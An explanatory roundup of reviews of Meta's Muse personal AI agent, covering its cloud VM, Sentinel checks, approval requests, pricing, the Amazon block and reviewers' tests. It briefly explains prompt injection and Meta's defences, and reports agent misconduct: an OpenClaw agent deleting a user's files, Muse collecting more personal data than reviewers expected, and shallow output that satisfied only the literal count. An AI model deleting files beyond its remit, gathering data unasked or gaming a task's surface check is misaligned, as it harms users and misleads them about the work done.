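# Hands-on reviews of Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent

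## What Muse is and what reviewers could test

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent. It carries out tasks in a person's email, calendar, financial accounts and web browser. Meta released it in the United States on 8 September 2026. Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by October. Reviewers came to very different verdicts, partly because they were not all testing the same thing. What Muse could do for a reviewer depended on how much access the reviewer gave it, when they tested it, and which other companies allowed it to use their services.

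### From answering to acting

An AI agent can carry out a task, such as booking a restaurant table, that a chatbot would only explain how to do. Both use the same sort of AI model, which produces text one small piece (a "token") at a time, according to TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026). The agent has different software around the model. When the model writes an instruction for a tool, such as a web search, the software carries it out and returns the result. The agent makes a plan, uses a tool, checks the result and repeats until the job is done or the user has to make a decision. Like a chatbot, an agent can make things up, but it may already have sent the false information in an email.

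Muse runs on a model from Meta's similarly named Muse Spark family. Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.3, six days before the agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the update was much better at coding and at agents' tasks. Reviewers of Muse judge the model together with everything Meta built around it, and it is often hard for them to tell which one caused a failure.

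Before Muse, OpenClaw, an agent that also took orders by chat message, had already spread widely among enthusiasts. Meta pitched Muse as an agent that would need no technical skill. Its own staff had used Muse since early 2026 under the internal name Hatch. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, the most detailed account of the design, Tarek Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta's AI unit, admitted that letting it run unattended in staff inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned".

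### The chat and the computer behind it

Users talk to Muse in a chat thread, much like a text conversation with a friend. They can name their Muse, change how it talks and choose its avatar. Design reviewers commented on the avatar and the app's Ideas tab. Muse is available through apps for iPhone and Android, on the web at muse.ai, and in WhatsApp.

Behind the thread, each user has a separate computer in Meta's cloud, which Meta calls the Muse Secure VM. A VM, or virtual machine, is a computer that exists as software on a larger one, isolated from the others on it. Each user's VM runs Linux and has storage, its own browser, which the user can watch at work, and enough power to write and run small programs. Because Muse runs in the cloud, it keeps working after the user closes the app and sends a message when something changes or when it needs permission. It can also run jobs on a schedule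 or split a large job among helper agents.

Muse keeps one long-running conversation and a memory of what the user has told it. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, gives the example of a dinner party, where Muse is supposed to recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations, even if the user mentioned them only once. Users can tell it to forget particular things.

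Users can give Muse access to other services, which its settings list as "Connectors". At launch, these included Google Workspace (Google's email, calendar and documents), Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify, Apple Health and Meta's own apps, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. For a service such as email, the user chooses whether Muse can only read or also send. The extent of this access came into dispute when one writer reported that Muse had read private messages. Muse can also build its own connection to an unlisted service if that service offers a public interface for other programs.

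Reviews of Muse are hard to compare, partly because a reviewer who links only a calendar is testing a rather different product from one who gives it access to email, money and health records. Vishal Shah, Meta's head of AI products, told Engadget that users would have to grow comfortable with giving Muse more access if they wanted it to be as helpful as possible. He may well be right, but Meta could also respond to any disappointed reviewer by saying that they connected too little.

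### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks Muse to find a carry-on suitcase for under $150 and buy it. Muse draws up a plan, opens the browser on its cloud computer and starts comparing shops. The model runs elsewhere, so some data has to leave that computer. Sheasha describes the amount as limited.

Sentinel, a separate program on the same machine, checks each of Muse's actions before it reaches the internet. Based on existing permissions, it allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Muse can usually view a shop's page without the user noticing, but users can change a setting so that Muse must ask before visiting any website.

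An attack could also come from the shop's page. In a "prompt injection", someone hides text in a web page or an email, hoping the model will mistake it for an instruction, for example to ignore the user and send their files to a stranger. An agent is an obvious target because it reads the open web, sees private data and can send things out. Meta uses a separate set of models and filters to inspect what goes into and comes out of the main model. It assumes these will sometimes fail, so it also runs Muse in a sealed-off part of the machine, where even full administrator rights give it no power over the rest. The safety programs run outside that part.

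If the shop requires a login, the machine fills in the password from separate storage, so the model never receives it. Muse then adds the suitcase to the basket and goes as far as the checkout.

Here the user receives an approval request, a message asking for permission to go ahead. Purchases always need one, according to TWiT. Emails need one by default, but users can change how often Muse checks with them, and it does some low-risk tasks without asking. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Meta's executives defended skipping approval for small tasks, arguing that people who have to approve everything start to approve without reading. Meta was also familiar with the risk of asking too little. Summer Yue, who works there, had posted about an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from Yue's own Mac.

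Once the user agrees, Muse pays through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe. Link issues a card number that works only for this purchase, so the shop never receives the user's real one. Link also covers eligible purchases against loss and damage and offers free returns. The suitcase purchase then appears in the audit trail, where the user can see what Muse has done and plans to do.

Nearly all of this account of the safeguards comes from Meta, as TWiT pointed out before testing the agent. Reviewers can watch the browser, check whether approval requests arrive, and read the audit trail. But ordinary use cannot show that the model never sees a password, that the audit trail is complete, or that Muse cannot bypass Sentinel. A reviewer could go a month without trouble only because they never opened a web page that could defeat the safeguards.

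People who try to break in would provide better evidence on that point. On launch day Meta invited anyone to try, offering up to $300,000 for valid reports of security flaws and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Sheasha promised only that Muse's mistakes would be rarer and do less damage.

### Price and availability

Muse is free up to a limit, which Meta measures in Muse tokens, its own unit. The two paid plans, which TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists as Power and Maximum, cost $20 and $100 a month and raise the limit. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) gave the free allowance as 100 million tokens a week and estimated a token at about four characters. That would come to about 400 million characters a week, but an agent uses tokens on the pages it reads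 and the steps it takes, as well as on what the user types. Testers have to find out how many errands the weekly allowance covers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expected the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users.

Geography kept more reviewers out than price did. Canada's App Store did not list Muse on launch day, as Quintet (2026) noted in *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*. Canadians got it ten days later, on Friday 18 September, according to Blake (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*. In mid-October, the US and Canada were still the only countries where Muse was available. The December rollout in the European Union came too late for the autumn's reviews; Vegvari (2026) reported it on the 7th in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*. The early reviews are therefore North American, and those from the first ten days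 cover the American release, with the agent working with American shops, restaurants and banks.

### Companies that shut Muse out

Late on 20 September, less than two weeks after the launch, Amazon blocked Muse from its store, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off the site, and Meta had refused. Users who sent Muse there after the block got an automatic message saying that access by "an unauthorised AI agent" broke the terms of use they had accepted (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*).

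*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) describes two complaints from Amazon. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request they send to its site, and Muse did not. Muse could also open a user's account pages and purchase history if the user told it to, which in Amazon's view amounted to "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".

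Those are reasonable concerns for a shop, but they are probably not Amazon's only ones. An agent that goes straight to the product skips the advertisements, which bring Amazon $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue. Herrera reported on 25 November that the two companies were in talks to end the block. The main points at issue were advertising and the handling of search results. The block was still in force then, and it was unclear whether a deal was near. The courts had not settled the matter either. In August an appeals court had dismissed Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can also shop for its user, but it left Amazon free to block agents that break its terms.

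The date of the block matters when interpreting the reviews. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that people use Muse most for shopping. Reviewers who tried to buy something on Amazon in the first twelve days were testing whether Muse could shop, but attempts in October were blocked, so their results are weak evidence of the agent's skill.

Restaurant bookings had a similar catch. Resy, a reservation service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reported in its launch story. A reviewer who used Muse there would have risked losing a personal account. OpenTable, another reservation service, was among the services that connected to Muse from the start.

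### What Meta promised about privacy

Meta promised not to share users' conversations with Muse, or the data on their cloud computers, with its advertising systems. But it acknowledged to Engadget that some of what Muse does, such as shopping, could still "indirectly" influence the ads a person sees. Muse itself carries no advertising, though Wang said Meta was looking at ways to earn money from commerce.

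By default, Meta may train its AI models on a user's interactions with Muse, including information from connected services. Users can turn this off, but reviewers who kept the default settings agreed to it. Meta says it first removes certain identifying details, such as names and email addresses.

At launch, no setting could stop Meta from being able to look inside a user's machine, which ran on Meta's equipment. Users had to rely on a company policy that barred staff from looking. David Singleton, the vice president in charge of engineering for Meta's consumer AI products, conceded to Wired that Meta had the technical means to look, according to SiliconANGLE.

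Meta's remedy is the Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read it. Meta promised it for "later this year", and Deutscher wrote on 21 September that a limited number of users were testing it. Meta does not appear to have released it more widely by early December 2026, so the autumn's reviewers were apparently relying on Meta's policy.

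Most of the published reviews date from September. Some writers published their first impressions in the week of the launch, while others gave Muse access to their accounts for a week or more before writing. Some testers worked through set lists of everyday tasks, and tests from October and November can be used to check the earlier results. Other writers discussed the product's design, reported a single incident, or argued against the idea of such an agent, which they could do without having used Muse.

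## First tries in the week of the launch

Engadget's reviewer found Muse easy to start using. The Verge's reviewer found that it did most of what it was supposed to do, but was unsettled by how much it had gathered about them. Gizmodo's writer spent launch day trying to use up the free allowance and didn't come close.

### Getting started

Engadget reported at the launch that Meta promised setting up Muse would take "no technical experience". Four days later, the site published *How To Get Started With Meta's New AI Agent, Muse*, in which Bell (2026) confirmed after a few days of testing that there was "very little learning curve". The article is a guide for new users, so this finding applies to the first steps and is little evidence of how well Muse works afterwards.

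Radochia (2026) agreed after a later test, writing in October in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* that Muse put the user at ease right away. A mascot greets new users, there is no blank page to fill, and Radochia felt no need to watch a video on how to phrase requests. Technology writers are not ideally representative of the general public, but Radochia also admitted to having been slow to warm to AI.

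The payments news site PYMNTS had a much worse start, reporting in *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* that setup took longer than the task itself. Muse needed the tester's Amazon login, shared through a secure link, before it could see past orders. Gmail and the calendar each needed separate authorization. The tester then tried three purchases, and none went through. Reordering the same toilet paper directly on Amazon took less than 30 seconds.

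Both findings can be true. Bell was writing about how much a new user has to learn, which is little, because Muse takes requests in ordinary language. PYMNTS counted what the user has to hand over before Muse can run a particular errand, and that grows with every service the errand involves. The 30-second comparison is also a bit unfair, since a user connects an account once and may then reorder toilet paper for years. But a user who connects everything and still has to finish the purchase by hand gains nothing from the setup.

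### A launch day spent making things

Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* describes an attempt to use as many tokens as possible on a free account by asking Muse to make things. Its writer chose this test because they had no busywork that they would trust an agent with. None of the requests needed an inbox, a calendar or a payment card.

The writer first asked Muse to redraw their author photo in Microsoft Paint or something similar. Muse had no such program on its Linux machine, so it wrote Python code that drew the portrait line by line. The writer then asked for a melody based on how a person might feel about the drawing, and for a side-scrolling game inspired by both. Muse then made a first-person shooter with several levels, filled with copies of the writer. It also built a retro-looking website to hold all of this and named it "Garden Signals".

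Muse did worse when the writer asked for quantity. They asked for 50 versions of the theme tune in different genres and got basically the same melody each time, mostly played on a different synthesized instrument. The "Dubstep" version was hard to tell from the "Sea Shanty" one, although the "Chiptune" version did sound like old video game music. Muse also made 50 animations to go with the songs, none of which made sense to the writer.

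Muse finished the songs surprisingly quickly. It seems to have checked only that 50 tracks existed, which is much easier for software than checking that a listener would hear 50 different genres. The same thing could happen with an errand. Asked for a list of ten hotels, Muse could return ten that are of little use to the person who asked.

The most ambitious request was a 3D adventure game, "Garden Quest". The player gathers golden notes while fending off slugs and spiders, and must beat a boss called the Blight to finish. Getting a playable version took several attempts and far longer than the earlier projects. The writer still considered it "a very bad game", and concluded that agents like Muse tend to do the bare minimum unless the user guides them through the work.

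The last project was an imitation Mac that runs in a web browser. It had a working paint program, a folder with the games Muse had made, and an "About This Computer" window. The writer had no complaints about this one. In all, the writer, who has little interest in programming, got three games, a website and the imitation Mac from Muse for free, though most of it was not very good.

The writer warned readers not to treat this as a product review, and said they had done nothing productive with Muse. The article is still decent evidence about the AI model and the cloud computer it works on. It shows that Muse can write programs that run and can keep adding to a project over many requests. But it includes almost nothing about Connections, approval requests or payments, the parts of Muse that could cost users money or embarrass them.

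### How far the free allowance goes

After the 50 animations, the writer asked Muse how much of the free allowance was gone. Muse replied that it was about 6% and that the writer was "nowhere near getting cut off". After Garden Quest and the imitation Mac, the total was about 11%, or roughly 11 million of the 100 million tokens allowed each week. Someone could repeat the whole session every day for a week and still have almost a quarter of the allowance left.

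The last two projects used nearly as many tokens as everything before them, probably because Garden Quest needed so many corrections. If so, how many tokens a person uses depends heavily on how often Muse gets things wrong the first time. These figures are rough, since they come from Muse's own messages and are rounded to whole percentages.

The result fits Alexandr Wang's expectation that most people would not need to pay, but we can't tell from it how many errands the free tier covers. An agent that monitors an inbox keeps using tokens while its owner is asleep, so a user with several scheduled jobs might use more than Gizmodo's writer did, even without asking for anything as elaborate as a game.

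The allowance may not stay this large, and Gizmodo's writer expected the price plan to change eventually. The writer linked the allowance to Meta's heavy spending on data centers, which may have left the company with spare computing power to offer users. A projection in April put Meta's capital expenditure for 2026 at $145 billion, and its free cash flow fell by 91% between the first and second quarters. In July, news emerged that Meta was looking to sell computing power to other companies, which critics took as a sign that it had built too much.

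### Errands that worked, and the unease about them

The Verge's reviewer turned Muse's avatar into a purple cat and tested the agent on the kinds of tasks Meta advertises, to see how well it performed given that Meta had "previously prioritized entertainment over productivity". According to AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, a short digest of the review under the same headline, shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, which the digest called real progress for Meta. But Muse had also gathered, on its own, far more personal information than the reviewer expected.

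AInauten gives no examples of that information. If Muse opened an account that the reviewer never meant to share, that would be a serious fault. If it only combined facts from accounts the reviewer had connected, it did what Meta built it to do. Meta gives the example of a grocery list based on a recipe video the user saved on Instagram, which requires Muse to look at what the user has saved.

In that second case, the success and the unease would both come from Muse's access to the user's email and calendar. A chatbot that helps plan a trip has to ask for the dates, the budget and who is coming. Muse can look for the answers in the email and calendar, which saves typing but also shows the user how much a program can work out from them. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) similarly argued the day after the launch that an agent meant to do things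 needs "the keys". Someone who connects very little would probably find Muse less creepy but also less useful.

Later reporting suggests that the reviewer's discomfort had a real basis. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) described internal instructions under which Muse maps users and their contacts, including people who don't use it. Discomfort alone is weak evidence of what a company does with data, because people can misjudge which features are harmful. AInauten advised anyone who wants to share as little data as possible to check the permissions first.

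It is also unclear what "mostly worked" includes. In *First Impression of Muse*, another early trial, the writer at MBI Deep Dives asked for an Airbnb near Mendocino, California, for eight adults from 26 to 31 December. Muse opened the site in its browser, entered the destination, dates and number of guests, and went through the results much as a person would. It then returned a long block of text listing options. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has long argued that text is a poor way to book travel because people need to see the places. One reviewer could fairly call this search a success, while another might object that the user still has to do most of the choosing. The writer acknowledged that a real request would have included more detail.

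Shopping mostly worked for The Verge, but PYMNTS failed to complete a single purchase. The same ambiguity may explain the difference, since Muse can find the right product and then fail to pay for it. The two testers may also have used different shops.

Even when a purchase goes through, the user may not gain much. In *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, Heer (2026) was unmoved by The Verge's review because few items on Heer's own to-do list were jobs for software. The list included watering plants and household repairs.

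### What a few days can show

A few days are enough to judge the setup, which mostly happens at the start, and to judge a single piece of work, such as Garden Quest, which is a bad game. First impressions are also worth reporting because many people will decide whether to keep using Muse based on their first hour.

Reliability is much harder to judge. Suppose a reviewer gives Muse ten errands and all ten go well. An agent that fails at one errand in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time, so a perfect score on a short test doesn't rule out a failure rate that most people would find unacceptable in an assistant.

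PYMNTS's three failed purchases probably weren't independent. A single fault in the payment step could have stopped all three, and Meta might have fixed it a week later. If the attempts had been independent, the failures would be strong evidence against Muse, because an agent that normally completes four purchases out of five would fail three in a row less than 1% of the time.

Short tests, even the New York Times's two-week one, are likely to miss rare errors. If Muse sends an email to the wrong person once in every thousand tasks, a reviewer who gives it 50 tasks has about a 5% chance of seeing it. But if each of the 10 million people who had set Muse up by October gave it one task a day, the same error would occur about 10,000 times a day.

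Muse's memory also takes time to evaluate. It is useful when it saves people from repeating themselves, and after three days they haven't told Muse much that they would need to repeat. The Verge's reviewer learned how much information Muse could gather, but couldn't tell in a few days whether it would use that information well a month later or detect when something was out of date. Unprompted suggestions are also hard to judge this early, because people may enjoy them in the first week but find them annoying by the fourth.

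Short tests probably also make the approval requests look better than they are. A reviewer in the first days of a test has good reason to read each request closely, because they will write about it, but an ordinary user who has already approved a hundred emails may not read the next one carefully.

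## Reviewers who gave Muse their accounts for a week or more

The most enthusiastic prominent review of Muse is Eli Tan's *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent* (2026). Tan, a reporter, connected Muse to email and bank accounts, used it nonstop for two weeks, and called it the most useful AI app they had ever used. Writers at TechRadar and Android Authority also gave Muse access to their inboxes and liked what it did there. The Android Authority writer kept using it into November but still wouldn't trust it to complete a hotel booking.

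### Two weeks with the bank accounts connected

The New York Times published Tan's review on 22 September, exactly two weeks after Muse came out, so the test must have started around launch day. Nearly all of it took place before Amazon blocked Muse. Malaysia's The Star reprinted the review on 27 September as *I gave my life over to Meta's AI agent* (2026), with the label "Opinion". The review is sometimes credited to a "Star columnist", but Tan is a reporter at the Times.

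Tan connected Google Docs, Google Sheets, Ticketmaster and OpenTable as well as the bank accounts and Gmail, according to The Week's *Muse* (2026), a digest of press reviews. Muse did dozens of everyday tasks for Tan, including ordering groceries, looking up recipes, scheduling meetings and booking dinners out. It also made a podcast and set lineups for fantasy football, an online game in which people pick teams of real players each week. Tan watched it work in a tiny browser window. Muse didn't buy anything without checking first, which supports Meta's account of the approval requests, at least for one reporter's purchases over two weeks.

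Some mistakes in these tasks are much easier to notice than others. If Muse orders the wrong milk, the user finds out when the bag arrives. If it schedules a meeting at an awkward time, a colleague may never mention it. Anyone can see that Muse has set a fantasy football lineup, but two weeks is far too short to tell whether it picks good ones, because so much depends on which players happen to score. Tan's experience is therefore better evidence that Muse can order groceries than that it can manage a team.

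The groceries also indicate that Muse could pay for things in September, at least at some shops. That had been in some doubt because PYMNTS had failed to complete any of its three purchases.

Tan ranked Muse against other AI apps. The ranking is informative because a technology reporter has probably tried a lot of them. But many are chatbots, which can't order groceries, so an agent could easily rank first and still take longer than ordering groceries by hand.

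Tan praised Muse, but with the reservation that it had required their most personal data and their trust. Tan was judging Muse with nearly everything connected, which matters for anyone thinking of following their example.

### The call to the dental insurer

Tan's review opens with a phone call Muse made to Tan's dental insurer. Tan had asked Muse to reach a representative and then connect them. Muse gave the insurer Tan's member ID, answered a security question, and then waited on hold.

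About ten minutes after Muse placed the call, Tan got a call from an unknown number. A voice said it had reached Anthem Dental, and Muse then transferred Tan to the representative. Tan was surprised by how much easier this made dealing with insurance.

Muse probably saved Tan only about ten minutes, minus the time it took to write the request. But many people dread these calls and put them off for weeks, so the main benefit may be that the call happens at all. Muse did the part that needs patience and sensibly left the conversation about the insurance to Tan, so the call doesn't show that Muse could dispute a bill or explain what a policy covers.

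Some phones can already wait on hold for their owners, but the owner has to dial and pass the identity check first. Muse passed the check itself, which is more impressive and more worrying. Insurers ask security questions to confirm that the caller is the customer. If a program can pass with a member ID and the right answer, so could a thief's program. Anyone who gives Muse these details has to trust that no web page or email will trick it into revealing them.

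The call's success also depended on Tan answering an unknown number, which many people never do. If Tan had ignored it, the representative might have hung up, and Muse would have had to call again and go to the back of the queue. We can't tell from one successful call how often that would happen, or how Muse would handle a confusing phone menu.

### An email that the user had missed

In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, published on 28 September, Lance Ulanoff described using Muse for help with work and vacation planning. He named its avatar "Charlie" and compared it to a fat, furry Pillsbury doughboy. Muse also occasionally sent him messages about things he might have forgotten, and he considered this proactivity its defining feature.

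On the first day, Ulanoff let Muse look through the inbox. It found an important message Ulanoff had missed and drafted a reply. Ulanoff edited the reply with Muse and then had it send the message. Ulanoff gave Muse this access with some trepidation, calling it "a fairly significant leap of faith". According to the article's headline, though, personal agents will probably change the world. TechRadar had also published a hostile opinion piece sixteen days earlier, Mike Moore's (2026) *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*.

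Finding a lost email is persuasive because the user immediately sees what they would have missed, but it doesn't show what Muse missed. Suppose 20 important messages arrive in a week, the user notices 17, and Muse finds one of the other three. The user is grateful for that one and doesn't know that two more are unread. To find out, someone would have to go through the whole inbox, which is the job Muse was supposed to take over.

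The problem could grow with time, because people who trust Muse to find important messages may read their email less carefully and then depend on Muse for more than three messages a week. A reviewer who still checks the inbox closely won't see this effect.

Ulanoff's reply is also an easier test than it may sound, because Ulanoff read and changed the draft before it went out and had a good chance of catching a bad sentence. Muse would need to be much more reliable to answer email while its user was asleep.

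### A week at Android Authority, and the weeks after it

Stephen Radochia of Android Authority published a first verdict on 6 October, after a week with Muse, and wrote about it again in November. Together, the two articles are the best evidence of which uses of Muse last beyond the first week.

In the first week, Radochia gave Muse three regular jobs. One was a news digest, with Muse searching the internet every couple of hours for the top stories on a wide range of topics. After a few messages about what to include, Muse sent a fairly diverse list that matched Radochia's interests.

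Muse also searched eBay twice a day for the vintage electronics Radochia collects, such as Palm handheld organizers and Apple PowerBook laptops. Some items on the first list were in poor condition, and others weren't quite what Radochia wanted. Radochia told Muse to include only items in excellent condition or new in the box, sort by newest listing, and show only auctions with a "Buy It Now" price, which lets a buyer skip the bidding. After that, the searches "worked perfectly".

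The third job was in Gmail. Radochia gets a lot of email from public relations agencies every day and wanted to pick out the offers of products to review. Muse found an important one that Radochia had missed, much as it had for Ulanoff. It also tracked whether Radochia had answered and what the agencies sent back.

Radochia (2026) wrote about Muse again on 14 November, in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*. The eBay searches and email scans were still running, and the scans had found several more things Radochia had overlooked. Radochia didn't include the news digest among the daily jobs described this time, but may still have been using it.

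The eBay searches are good evidence about Muse's memory, which nobody could judge properly in the first few days. Radochia had to explain the preferences early on, and Muse was still using them several weeks later. At two searches a day, it would have run close to 80 between the two articles. Tan's dozens of errands covered far more kinds of task, but Radochia's searches are better evidence of whether Muse can keep doing one job. Like the email scans, though, they don't show what Muse missed, because Radochia wouldn't know about a bargain it failed to list. They also don't show whether Muse would notice if Radochia lost interest in Palm organizers.

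Radochia estimated that the eBay search would otherwise take 30 minutes a night. That would come to almost 20 hours over the 39 days between the two articles. The true saving is probably smaller, because Radochia gave the search as an example of how busy people let their hobbies slip, which suggests that on many nights Radochia would not have searched at all. On those nights, Muse helped Radochia keep up the hobby but saved no time. eBay's own saved searches could also do some of this work, since they have filters such as "Buy It Now" and send alerts when something new matches. Beyond that, Muse set up the search from a plain description and may have judged the condition of the items better than a filter can.

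By November, the searches had also led Radochia to spend a few dollars on things Muse recommended, and Radochia wasn't sure this was good.

Muse also helped Radochia plan a drive to Florida, choosing hotels within the budget and working out stops along the way. Radochia thought it did an excellent job. Muse opened the right hotel reservation pages, but Radochia didn't yet trust it to complete the bookings. Muse also sent gentle reminders of upcoming events, with useful suggestions for preparing for them.

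In October, Radochia had been similarly unsure about letting AI make purchases, even though, according to Muse, a human has the final say before any money is spent. So several weeks of good results had led Radochia to rely on Muse to find things, but not to pay for them. This seems reasonable, because a bad list of eBay items wastes a minute, while a hotel room booked for the wrong night could cost more than a hundred dollars. Radochia also learned very little from the successful searches about how Muse handles a checkout.

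### What several weeks of use cost

Radochia's figures are the clearest indication so far of how much the free allowance covers. The news digest, eBay searches and email scans together used about 6% of the weekly allowance per day, or roughly 6 million tokens. That comes to about 42 million a week out of the 100 million Meta gives away. In November, Radochia reported never having used more than half of a week's allowance.

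Gizmodo's writer used about 11% of the free tier's allowance in a long session of making games and songs. Radochia's scheduled jobs used almost four times as much over a week because they run every day. Someone with twice as many jobs would still just about fit within the free tier.

The $20 plan provides 500 million tokens a week and the $100 plan provides 3 billion. Radochia thought Muse would be worth $20 a month because it produced value every week, but couldn't imagine running anything intense enough to justify $100. Radochia was still using Muse for free, though, and many people who say they would pay for an app cancel once they are charged.

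### The same errands on a rival agent

For the November article, Radochia also tried ChatGPT Dots, OpenAI's rival agents, which run in the background like Muse. Radochia gave a Dot the same regular jobs, searching eBay a few times a day and filtering email, and it did both just as well. It planned the Florida trip a little differently, but its route and hotels made sense.

Radochia found the Dot more versatile. It can send messages through a phone's normal texting service, whereas Muse needs its own app or WhatsApp. The Dot also has access to the user's other ChatGPT conversations and projects. Radochia uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get modern computers to communicate with old ones, and the Dot already had information about this work and could help manage it without being asked.

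Radochia still chose to stay with Muse for now. A Dot requires a ChatGPT Pro account, which starts at $100 a month, and Radochia acknowledged that the price "absolutely skews" the comparison. Radochia also preferred Muse's appearance and liked having it on the home screen.

If a Dot can search eBay and sort email as well as Muse can, many of the benefits reviewers describe probably come from giving any capable agent access to an inbox and letting it work on a schedule, rather than from Muse itself. Muse's advantage in this test was mostly that it was free. Radochia expected that Meta might start charging for it. Even then, the $20 plan would be much cheaper than a Dot, so the choice would become difficult only for someone who wanted the extra features.

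### Growing comfortable, or growing suspicious

Reece Rogers of Wired, quoted in The Week, found Muse's ability to browse the web "genuinely impressive" but wondered whether it was "more obsessed with collecting data about me" than with helping. The more Rogers used Muse, the more each exchange felt like an excuse to get Rogers to upload more personal data to Meta.

Rogers and Radochia were both reacting to Muse's memory. When Muse remembers that a collector only wants items that are new in the box, the collector doesn't have to repeat it, but Meta's system also holds a record of what that person likes to buy. Both effects grow stronger in a longer test. A longer test still can't show which reviewer is right, because that depends on what Meta does with the data, which users can't see from the app.

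In late November, Jonathan Bell (2026) took a cooler view in *Extended musings on Meta Muse* after a couple of weeks with the agent. Bell writes for the design magazine Wallpaper and is not the Bell who wrote Engadget's guide. Bell thinks Muse has no purpose unless the user grants it a long list of permissions covering email, calendar, messages, Meta's social networks and even some banking. As Bell understood it, the general opinion is that Muse can overstep, intrude on conversations and be extremely deferential, and that it readily creates "busywork around hitherto non-existent tasks".

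Bell presented these complaints as a consensus, so they are weaker evidence than a description of something Muse did to Bell. But the complaint about busywork matters for any long test. Suppose Muse suggests six tasks a day and the user accepts them all. The audit trail will show six completed tasks, and the user may feel well looked after, even if four of the tasks never needed doing. Radochia liked getting such suggestions. A reviewer could check for busywork by listing each morning what they planned to do, then counting how many of Muse's tasks were on the list. Some of the best suggestions would fail this check, such as the reply to an email that Ulanoff didn't know about, but it would show how much of the work Muse suggested.

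### Who agrees to a long test

All of these reviewers were willing to give Muse access to their personal data, which many people are not. Andrew Grush (2026) refused to use it and gave his reasons in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, which Android Authority published on 2 October, four days before it published Radochia's first review.

Grush loves AI, especially the idea of AI that works silently in the background, but finds it hard to trust in its current state and trusts Muse even less. Radochia, a late convert to AI, had expected little from Muse. So it would be wrong to dismiss the long reviews as the work of AI enthusiasts. Radochia's earlier doubts make the praise a bit more convincing, although low expectations are also easier to exceed.

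People who would mind most about Meta having their email don't connect it, so these reviews leave them out. Tan and Ulanoff both hesitated but then connected their accounts. If a thousand randomly chosen people had to connect their bank accounts for two weeks, their average verdict would probably be less favorable, even if Muse did every task as well as it did for these reviewers.

Technology journalists also have unusual inboxes. Radochia gets so many messages from public relations agencies that a good filter is very useful. A nurse or a bus driver may get only a few emails a day that need an answer, so a filter would be less useful to them. Parents have different needs, and Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager* comes from a writer with a family of five.

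The long reviews also don't properly compare using Muse with doing the work unaided. PYMNTS did when it timed the toilet paper order on Amazon, and Muse was much slower. The closest equivalents in the long reviews are Tan's ten minutes on hold and Radochia's half hour on eBay, and Radochia's figure is an estimate.

The reviews also don't count errors. Tan's "dozens" of tasks could mean 30 or 90. Even with an exact number, calculating a failure rate would require a record of how many tasks Muse got wrong, how many it finished only after a correction, and how many the user gave up on. Corrections matter because a result like Radochia's disappointing first eBay list would be a failure to someone who tried Muse once but a minor delay to someone who kept the search running for weeks.

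Radochia could easily test the eBay search properly. Every other evening for a month, Radochia could search by hand before looking at Muse's list, then note how long the search took and which good items appeared on only one of the two lists. That would show how many bargains Muse misses and whether it saves half an hour. The manual searches would take about seven and a half hours in total.

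## Tests on set lists of everyday tasks

Some reviewers gave Muse a list of separate jobs. Three of them, PYMNTS, the podcast network TWiT and an unnamed writer, reported results for 18 jobs in total, and Muse completed nine. It succeeded at nearly all the jobs that required only reading, searching or making something, but failed all eight that required a booking, a signup or an order with another organization.

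### Email, credit cards, health data and children

The longest list of failures comes from a writer who gave Muse access to email, credit cards and health data and then asked for help with family chores. Pareesa Afreen summarized the test in *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (The News International, 19 September 2026). The results are therefore second-hand, and Afreen doesn't name the writer or the outlet. Afreen also doesn't give the wording of the requests, and some of the failures may have come from how the writer asked.

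Muse started well. It turned a cluttered inbox into a daily digest of important emails and found an unused subscription in the credit card statements.

Afreen thinks agents could in theory help most with jobs involving children, but Muse failed at all four in the review. It couldn't organize a birthday party at a trampoline park because too much of the job depended on human judgement. It couldn't complete a school signup form because the form required a Google login. It couldn't follow the planning for a Girl Scouts group because it had no access to the WhatsApp conversation where the planning took place. When it tried to renew a Girl Scouts membership, the payment page timed out.

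Muse couldn't read the parents' WhatsApp group, even though Meta owns WhatsApp and users can talk to Muse there. Talking to Muse in one chat didn't let it see the others. The other parents may well have preferred this, since they had never agreed to let an AI agent read their messages.

The health tasks went a little better. Muse looked at the writer's resting heart rate in Apple Health and suggested better sleep, which Afreen called reasonable but unremarkable. A chatbot with no access to the data could have given the same advice. Muse then tried to book an annual physical. It collected the writer's date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number, but couldn't get past the insurance check.

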